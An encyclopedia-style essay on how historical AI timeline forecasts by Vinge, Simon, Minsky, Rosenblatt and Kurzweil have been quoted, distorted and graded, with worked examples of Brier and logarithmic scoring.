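# How past AI forecasts are quoted and reused in debates about AI timelines

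## What a forecast states and how quoting can change it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s. People who argue about AI today quote the old ones as evidence that the field always overpromises or that experts keep underestimating progress. Which conclusion a forecast appears to support often depends on which words of the original they quote.

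Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Popular Science quoted the sentence in its obituary, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, and judged that his visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year". The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes the same sentence on its page *Vernor Vinge*, but counts the forecast as a miss because the thirty years ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence.

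Both left out a sentence from the body of the essay. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so he gave calendar years to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity": "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." On that wording, the forecast can't be called a miss until the end of 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated the range in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, and said he still held to the schedule. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* prints both sentences but labels only the first "oft-quoted".

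### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that others can check specifies an event, a date, a probability, any conditions, and a speaker. Vinge's essay is vague about most of these, which is normal for the genre.

In his abstract, he predicted the *means* to create superhuman intelligence, while in the body he predicted its creation. A generous reader could say that the means existed in 2023 even though superhuman intelligence did not. He also listed four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Scoring his forecast on AI alone therefore tests a narrower claim than the one he made.

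Vinge expressed his probability only with the word "surprised", which could mean a 5% or a 25% chance of falling outside the range, and later readers can't tell which. *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, by Max More, quotes a 1990s interview in which Vinge said he did not regard the event as a certainty. Even in that interview, the range starts in 2004, a year earlier than in his original forecast. Vinge stated his conditions later in the original text. He wrote that if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people assumed, hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. By 2010 he was calling the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, which excludes every future in which a catastrophe comes first.

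The date a forecast gives can depend heavily on how the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, compares two medians from one 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. A writer can therefore accurately quote either a near date or a far one from the same survey.

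### One distribution, several dates

Most careful forecasters do not hold a single date. They spread their belief over many years, and the trouble starts when somebody asks for one number. Suppose that a forecaster (an invented one) gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that period | 8% | 16% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 47% |
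| Running total | 8% | 24% | 37% | 46% | 53% | 100% |

The mode, the single year with the highest probability, is 2027. The cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date, is 24% at the end of 2027 and passes 50% in 2030, so the median is 2030. The average date is later than both the mode and the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. If the last 47% of the probability centres on 2045, the average is about 2036.

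"She predicted AGI in 2027" is a fair description of the mode of her forecast, but it leaves out the 76% chance she gave to AGI coming later. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, people will tell her she was wrong, even though she thought that outcome was about three times as likely as not.

### Five changes to check for

When a quotation distorts a forecast, the quoter has usually dropped the probability, replaced one statistic with another, redefined the event, left out a condition, or credited the claim to the wrong person or group.

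Headlines usually omit a forecast's probability. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI at 2028 or 2029 and spoke of what "could" happen, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. That headline keeps the "could" but omits 2029. A second title on the same page, which somebody will probably quote in 2029, reads "predicts AGI by 2028" and omits both.

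A swapped statistic is harder to spot because the number stays the same. If a reporter calls 2027 the invented forecaster's median, he doubles her stated chance for that date, from 24% to 50%. In a real case, 2027 was one author's mode but no longer his median when the scenario *AI 2027* was published in 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, later complained of "substantial errors" in news articles about the scenario's dates.

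Quoting a forecast can change the event it predicts, as happened with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) credits his 1988 book *Mind Children* with foreseeing human-level AI in 2028. But by the article's own account, Moravec put the brain's capacity at ten trillion operations per second and projected that computing power would reach that level in 2028. That is a date for hardware, and human-level AI would also need software. Meanwhile, the general list of the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) marks as falsified a Moravec line, also from 1988, about "humanlike abilities by around 2010". Vinge, writing in 1993, reported Moravec's estimate as ten to forty years until "hardware parity". Counted from the 1992 workshop Vinge was describing, that range runs from 2002 to 2032 and includes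 both 2010 and 2028.

People who quote forecasts leave out the conditions because they are dull. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and scaling, and they list a credit squeeze and regulation among the things that could end it. If a forecaster gives 24% "provided investment continues" and investment then collapses, the forecast should be voided, as a bookmaker voids a bet on a cancelled race. If the condition was left out when the forecast was quoted, readers will count it as an ordinary miss instead.

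The last change is in who is said to hold the view. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it as a warning from scientists and experts. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented the signatories' view as if a divided field agreed on it. The statement did not predict a date, but forecasts that do are also attributed too broadly. "Experts expect" may rest on one chief executive's forecast, or on a poll with an unusual sample. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents to one well-known set of expert polls came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

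### How to score a forecast

Scoring begins with resolution, which means deciding under stated criteria whether the event happened. The simplest method then marks each forecast as a hit or a miss. Probabilities need an extra rule for this, and that rule largely determines the score. If 2027 ends without AGI, the invented forecaster's 24% is a hit when every probability below 50% counts as a "no", but a miss when her forecast was recorded as "predicted 2027".

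The Brier score avoids this by using the stated probability itself. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is again better. A 50% forecast scores 1 bit, a 25% forecast of something that happens scores 2, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

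| Stated chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Brier, if it arrives | Brier, if it does not | Bits, if it arrives | Bits, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (what she said) | 0.58 | 0.06 | 2.06 | 0.40 |
| 50% (her "median" misquoted) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% ("predicted 2027") | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | infinite |

The bottom row shows her scores under a bare quotation. She gets the worst possible score instead of a good one if AGI fails to arrive, and an unearned perfect score if it does.

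On average, both rules reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 20% and says 20% expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she rounds down to "it won't happen", she expects 0.20, and if she hedges at 50%, she gets 0.25. Hit-or-miss scoring gives her no reason to say 20% instead of a flat "no", since it counts both the same.

The logarithmic score can also grade a whole distribution, and this sometimes reverses the popular verdict. For example, suppose AGI arrives in 2030. A forecaster known for "2027" gave 2030 a 7% chance, so her penalty is 3.8 bits. A more cautious forecaster spread his probability evenly over fifty years, which gave 2030 a 2% chance, so his penalty is 5.6 bits. Her forecast scores better because it gave the correct year three and a half times as much probability, even though the usual retelling would be that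 she missed by three years and he never committed to a date.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose she gave an event a 20% chance and it happened. If she is well calibrated, about 20% of the events to which she gives that chance happen. Suppose we suspect that 40% of them do. The outcome favours the suspicion by two to one, so somebody who began undecided between the two possibilities would still give her a one-in-three chance of being well calibrated. Had the event not happened, the odds would have moved only four to three in her favour. Fifty such forecasts would be much stronger evidence, because about ten of the events should happen if she is well calibrated, give or take three, and about twenty if the suspicion is right.

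That arithmetic assumes fifty separate questions. Forecasts about AI tend to hang on the same few trends in computing and investment, so fifty of them may carry the information of far fewer. There are not many to begin with. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of that report and its human authors checked it, but this finding is easy to believe.)

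Forecasts made in words rather than numbers are the hardest to score. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes those words and lists the forecast as falsified. Good's Brier score would be 0.26 if he meant 51%, barely worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but 0.81 if he meant 90%. His phrase fits both probabilities, and one outcome cannot strictly falsify either.

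### What people use old forecasts for

Some people quote past forecasts to discredit a person or a field. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) applies the old joke about fusion power to superhuman AI, saying it is permanently twenty years away. The blogger Scott Alexander criticizes a skeptic of AI progress in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He tells Pinker, a psychologist, that he seems to have thought further gains implausible at each new GPT model since 2019, and says he would enjoy reading Pinker's own words back to him on a stage.

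The same material can build a reputation, as Infobae's article does for Moravec. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania addresses the broader claim that people in the AI industry deserve trust because they have been right so often. He accepts that they were right about how fast AI would improve, but points out that the transformation of the economy is a separate prediction, and he sees little evidence of it so far. This distinction seems right to me for any track record. Correct forecasts are a reason to trust further forecasts of the same kind of event, and extending that trust to other kinds needs an argument.

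A third use is to supply a base rate, the share of past forecasts that came true, as a starting point for judging the next one. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one hit, or 20%. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. The sample is not random, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions (selection) and six more forecasts on its list have yet to come due (censoring). *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* uses a larger collection and assigns each prediction a single "median AI" date. This makes the predictions comparable, but it removes the same details that the five changes do.

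Others line up old forecasts to show a trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups, himself included, had expected too little. Sarma and colleagues describe a trend in the forecasts themselves, reporting that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This shift shows that forecasters changed their minds, but only outcomes can show whether they were right to do so. Hindsight bias also interferes, because people tend to remember having expected what happened.

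Even if the quotations were corrected, people would still disagree about what the record means. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AGI stem less from technical facts than from competing interpretations of technological history. In their account, "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics" disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what time span prediction makes sense, and whether technology grows exponentially or levels off.

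The long-running dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis is an example of the third question. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens at a ceiling. Early data cannot distinguish the two curves, because a quantity at 5% of its ceiling on the standard S-curve still grows at 95% of the exponential rate. Forecasts made with Modis's method have also been wrong. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now near 92%. Kurzweil says he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off.

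Fisher and Severini's argument explains why a missed date so rarely changes anyone's mind, though they do not study the quoting of old forecasts. Someone who believes progress is exponential can treat the miss as a delay, while someone who believes it follows an S-curve takes the miss as a sign that progress is reaching its limit. A stronger sceptic, who thinks long-range prediction is hopeless, can attribute even a correct forecast to luck. The argument is weaker for near dates and precise events, where a test score or a count can settle the matter whatever anyone thinks of history. It is strongest for forecasts like that of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 extended a law he had drawn from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

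## Simon, Minsky and the perceptron: predictions from 1957 to 1970

The quotations people most often use to show that AI researchers promise too much come from the field's first fifteen years, and nearly all are from four men. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the first programs to search for proofs of theorems. Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, designed the perceptron, an early neural network. The only source for two of the best-known passages, however, is a reporter.

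### The ten-year predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also made four predictions for the next ten years. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed the speech and described it as joint work, so the claims are Newell's as well.

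Simon based his four predictions on the speed of research. He also warned his audience that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few", in a passage that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. All four predictions were due by November 1967, and the year each came true depends on how one reads it.

| Prediction | Generous reading | Strict reading |
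|---|---|---|
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | Met in 1997 | Void, if only people may hold the title |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Met in 1996 | Not met in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | All but met when Simon spoke | Met in the 1990s at the earliest |
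| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Partly met, some years late | Never met |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, but beating him did not give it his title. A lawyerly reader could therefore say that the clause about the rules cancels the forecast. That won't do, because the clause covers a computer strong enough to win and shut out by officials, and no such computer existed in 1967. The best programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an anonymous online archive of failed predictions. Some people could see this coming. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess".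 (He also remembers the speech as a presidential address of 1956.)

The theorem prediction may have come true on 10 October 1996, when a program by Bill McCune of Argonne National Laboratory finished an eight-day run with a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in Boolean algebra. McCune had given the program the conjecture, so it proved the theorem without discovering it, and a strict reading of "discover" would require a date after 1996. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post about the result, places the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and logic, which makes "important" debatable. Colton (2007) found the wording slippery enough to examine what counts as a discovery in mathematics before assessing the prediction.

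Simon had told the same audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in the style of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. To fulfill his prediction about music, a computer therefore had to do little more than satisfy several judges instead of one, with music of "considerable" aesthetic value instead of music that was aesthetically "interesting". Under a stricter reading, the usual candidate for fulfilling the prediction is the music that David Cope's programs composed late in the century. Simon never said how many critics had to approve, or whether they could know that a machine had composed the music.

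The prediction about psychology is the only one that nobody can defend by saying it came true late, because most psychological theories are still not computer programs. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, which may be most of what Simon hoped for.

Simon gave no probabilities. If he was certain, each miss gets the worst possible Brier score, 1.00. If he would instead have given each prediction a 60% chance, each miss scores 0.36. Four independent predictions at 60% would all miss about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). Simon's predictions were not independent, because all four depended on the pace of the same research. If that pace alone had decided all four, the chance of four misses would have been 40%. The four misses are therefore stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one miss would be, but much weaker evidence than four independent misses.

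The speech immediately drew criticism, at first for its vocabulary. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in 1958 that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining those terms. Simon and Newell replied in print and stood by their wording, but defending the wording did not justify the ten-year deadline. Later sympathizers have usually conceded that the deadline was wrong but argued that the direction was right, because most of the predicted feats were achieved in forty years instead of ten.

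Simon also said in the speech that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, a claim that cannot be scored. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, notes that the claim has no explicit date but thinks that, alongside the ten-year predictions, it suggests a few decades.

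### "Any work that a man can do"

In his other famous forecast, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people who quote this cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which puts the deadline in 1985. Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a teaching page on early AI, dates the prediction to the late 1960s but still gives 1985 as the deadline, which shortens the twenty years to about fifteen.

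The sentence's context matters more than its date. Simon began the sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". In the second, he predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work in rough surroundings, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches in an hour, while a man can process one invoice or dig one trench. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 50 invoices for each trench it digs, while the man gives up only one. An employer short of machines would therefore leave the digging to the man. So Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything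 and that people would still have jobs.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting anything like high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat people on cost as well as quality. He is surely right about cost, since Simon expected people to remain the cheaper choice for some work. Simon's technological claim is harder to defend, because no machine of 1980 or 1985 could do every kind of work that a man can do, whatever it would have cost. In context, Simon was predicting a level of technical ability rather than the end of human employment, but the forecast was wrong on either reading. Simon's economic forecast, which hardly anyone quotes, has proved much more accurate.

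### Minsky in his own words and in Life magazine

Minsky made two relevant predictions in his own words. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but "may" is too weak for the statement to count as a failed prediction. He made a much stronger prediction in a 1967 book, where he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

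A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so the 1967 forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997. By then computers had largely mastered chess, but not ordinary conversation or the recognition of everyday objects. A lenient reader might argue over the meaning of "substantially", but could hardly defend "few compartments". The forecast was wrong, and Minsky had made it confidently, saying he was convinced.

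The most widely circulated version is much more extreme. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius within months of reaching that level.

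Minsky denied making the statement attributed to him, and Muehlhauser collected the evidence from several histories of the field. Pamela McCorduck reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and denied the quotations. Daniel Crevier reported that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement and issued a letter against the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up" and that at the time he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that an intelligent machine was between four and four hundred years away.

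Minsky's denial is not conclusive. Muehlhauser could find no copy of the 1970 rebuttal, and the earliest evidence he found of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range dates from 1981, after the three to eight years had passed, so Minsky may have misremembered what he said. The journalist John Horgan writes in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (2026) that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's asked him not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky had said it three times. Minsky may therefore have said something of the kind to Darrach without meaning it as a forecast.

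Even so, Darrach is an unreliable source. His article opens with the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into rooms until it finds the right one. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team had been changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Crevier wrote that the robot could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". His article describes Minsky and a colleague starting a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which is hard to reconcile with the quotation. Three to eight years would also be a surprisingly large change from Minsky's forecast three years earlier, when he had written "within a generation".

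On this evidence, the Life quotation should not count in Minsky's track record. Without it, his error is smaller and he seems less reckless, but the prediction in the 1967 passage was still wrong.

Later writers have mostly ignored the dispute. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* gives the words as his, sets the predicted arrival at 1978, the far end of the range, and marks the case closed. *This week in The History of AI*, a web column, also repeats the claim as Minsky's and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Another remark that Darrach credited to Minsky has changed even more. In Life in 1970, it was a warning about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has Minsky saying in 1967 that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", which looks like a garbled form of the same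 line with an earlier date and an added deadline.

### The perceptron in 1958

Rosenblatt's reputation for overpromising rests largely on a wire story that The New York Times printed on 8 July 1958. According to its opening sentence, the US Navy, which was supporting the work, expected his machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be "conscious of its existence". A reporter wrote that sentence and attributed the expectation to the Navy, but Rosenblatt also took part in the coverage. He spoke to the paper for a second article, which ran on 13 July under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recounts.

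Rosenblatt (1958) published his own account that summer in the research bulletin of his employer, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. He opened it almost as boldly as the newspapers, announcing the imminent birth of a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". The results he described were modest. The perceptron connected light sensors at random to a layer of "association units", and a unit's output grew stronger the more it was active. He calculated that a version with 100 association units for each of two answers, after being shown 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time about a shape it had already been shown and 85% of the time about a new one. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

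He then listed possible uses, roughly in order of difficulty. The machine could in principle read print and obey spoken commands. He placed automatic speech translation a stage beyond what seemed attainable, and automatic pilots and a robot passenger for spacecraft further off. He gave no dates for these uses, and wrote that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future" and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years". The article does not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness.

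Little here can be checked against outcomes. Rosenblatt gave only one firm date, scheduling a working model within the next year. The Navy's list was absurd as a description of the perceptron, but as a forecast about computers in general it named no year, so strictly it cannot have failed. The fair complaint against Rosenblatt is about his tone, since a reader who stopped after his first paragraph would have come away with much the same idea as a reader of the Times.

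### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser set out to test the common view that AI has often been overhyped and that people should therefore trust today's forecasts less. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, traced many published predictions to their original sources, and considered how he would have judged them at the time.

He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed them. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. He does not count it as a second round of the same mistake, which leaves the story of repeated overhype with only one of its two examples.

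He thought Simon's speech and Minsky's 1967 passage were real examples of over-optimism, as were the forecasts of I. J. Good, who sometimes gave ranges. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until 1972 to 1989, provided that it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Both ranges have passed, so Good's over-optimism can't be explained by people leaving out his uncertainty when they quote him.

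Muehlhauser's charge of exaggeration concerns the Life article, Simon's twenty-year prediction, and the habit of treating a few enthusiasts' views as everyone's. Most early AI papers contained no forecast about human-level machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

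The best evidence of what the wider field expected is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near it. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly three quarters expected this to take longer than Simon had allowed in 1960, and the largest group put it after 2022. The survey came late, when enthusiasm may already have been fading, and nobody asked the respondents how sure they were. Even so, the answers fit poorly with the idea that the whole profession was promising human-level machines by 1980.

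He did not use the early record to derive a correction factor for present forecasts. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in collections of old predictions, because their compilers had mostly gathered what was easy to find.

### From "wrong then" to "wrong now"

People have argued for more than forty years that past failures discredit present forecasts. A quarter of a century after the speech appeared in print, a review in The New York Review of Books quoted Simon and Newell's words about thinking machines to challenge the claims of the expert-systems boom. The quotations were still in use in July 2026, when the list in Boys Who Cried AI included both the chess prediction and the Life quotation. Conversable Economist draws the milder lesson that, although the optimism of 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded, the most expert and imaginative people in the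 field are probably prone to understate its difficulties.

The best reason to apply the verdict on the early forecasts to current ones is that the causes of the old errors may still be present. Early researchers built programs that solved small problems and took them for the first step towards general intelligence. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy". In the same article, Patrick Winston of MIT described a second cause: when money was scarce, researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". An impressive demonstration can still mislead the people who built it, and AI companies still have to persuade investors. Informed doubters, including Shannon and, a little later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, did little to change the optimists' minds.

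At least one of the early errors, underestimating the hardware AI would need, was specific to its time. In 1961 Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast. People who thought such hardware might be nearly enough were bound to expect quick results from better programming. Forecasters who now extrapolate from years of measured performance are not making that mistake, though their extrapolations may fail for other reasons.

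The failures of 1967 and 1980 also aren't enough by themselves to show whether human-level AI is more likely to arrive in 2030 or in 2100, because those forecasts would have missed in either case. They are evidence about how much to trust people in the field who say "soon".

Suppose that before hearing from enthusiasts, you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If enthusiasts say "soon" 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it is not, hearing them say it should raise your estimate to about 27%. If they say it 90% of the time in both cases, your estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if they are more likely to say "soon" when AGI is far off, and nothing in the record from 1957 to 1970 shows that. The old failures can justify ignoring an enthusiast's prediction, but not treating it as evidence that AGI is far off.

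A listener in 1961 could still have weighed the arguments themselves. In a panel discussion that year, McCarthy and Minsky both pressed John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to expect more from computers. Pierce, who said he was no expert on them, was "not at all converted", and when Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly among optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up close to Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that nobody can be sure of this in hindsight.

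## Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the people who graded them

Simon's four predictions of 1957 are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, but Ray Kurzweil gave his critics many more to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, mostly in flat present-tense statements without probabilities. His predictions for 2009 are largely about better consumer electronics, though they also cover schools, business, war and medicine. He describes a stranger 2019, in which people touch each other in virtual worlds, simulated salespeople handle most business, and paper books have almost vanished.

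Graders, himself included, have since given his predictions marks ranging from 94% to 7%.

### The marks

Kurzweil gave himself the highest marks. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The often-repeated figure of 86% combines the correct and essentially correct predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that in an earlier count he found only 108 predictions for the same year and passed 102 of them, or 94%.

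Alex Knapp at Forbes disagreed and found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures, and cited one critic who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had Kurzweil's whole chapter of predictions for 2009 graded. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people returned 531 marks, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia gave harsher marks, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate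 Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that 52% of those marks were "false".

The lowest mark comes from the programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions* (2022), who graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

| Grading | Predictions for | Statements | Graders | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | Himself | 78%, or 86% with "essentially correct" |
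| Armstrong, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | Volunteers | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 12%, or 24% with "weakly true" |
| Luu, 2022 | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | Himself | 7% |

Luu graded a different list from Kurzweil's 147 predictions. Luu's list runs from a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985 to virtual reality predicted for 2019, and it leaves out statements he thought too vague to judge. This difference explains part of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%. The gap between Kurzweil's 86% and Armstrong's 42% is more informative because both figures cover the same chapter.

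### Why graders disagreed

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "cables are disappearing" and that printers, displays and pointing devices would communicate by short-range radio. He marked this correct, pointing out that he had not said cables would be gone. Armstrong tried out his grading method on ten randomly chosen paragraphs, including this one. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he described an office full of cables but rated the prediction "weakly true". A reader who marked the same ten paragraphs called it false because wired devices were still more common. Luu also marked it wrong, adding that cables hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022. They disagreed about whether "disappearing" means becoming less common or nearly extinct, but hardly at all about the state of the world.

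Kurzweil also predicted that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He marked this correct because some army units had such displays and Japanese companies sold them. Luu objected that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use can't count as a successful prediction. Luu has the better argument, because if a few users are enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it and his readers learned nothing about the future from it. Armstrong guarded against this in the instructions he published in a second *Assessing Kurzweil* post, where he asked graders whether somebody who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

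Kurzweil graded himself most generously on dictation. He had predicted that people would create most text using speech recognition, with far greater accuracy than human transcribers. In 2010 he conceded that most text was not dictated, but he still graded the prediction "partially correct" because phone apps had begun to offer dictation. Armstrong marked it false. Kurzweil also passed his prediction that at least half of all transactions would be online, citing the trillions of dollars in daily currency trading. Counting purchases instead of dollars would have given a different answer.

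Scores also depend on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers received this as two statements and marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil thus got half marks although the technology had not arrived, while a grader who treated the passage as one forecast would have given him no credit. Splitting explains much of the disagreement over Armstrong's ten trial paragraphs. Armstrong found five of them at least partly true. The reader who graded them again passed only one or two because he required every part of a paragraph to be right, and he expected that grading sentence by sentence would have raised the score.

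Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category includes predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two, such as the claim that most purchases of books, music and games would involve no physical object. Armstrong also allowed for lateness by giving every prediction until the end of 2011, but his volunteers still passed only about half as large a share as Kurzweil did. Most of the difference must therefore come from how Kurzweil and the volunteers interpreted the wording of the predictions, rather than from how they treated late ones.

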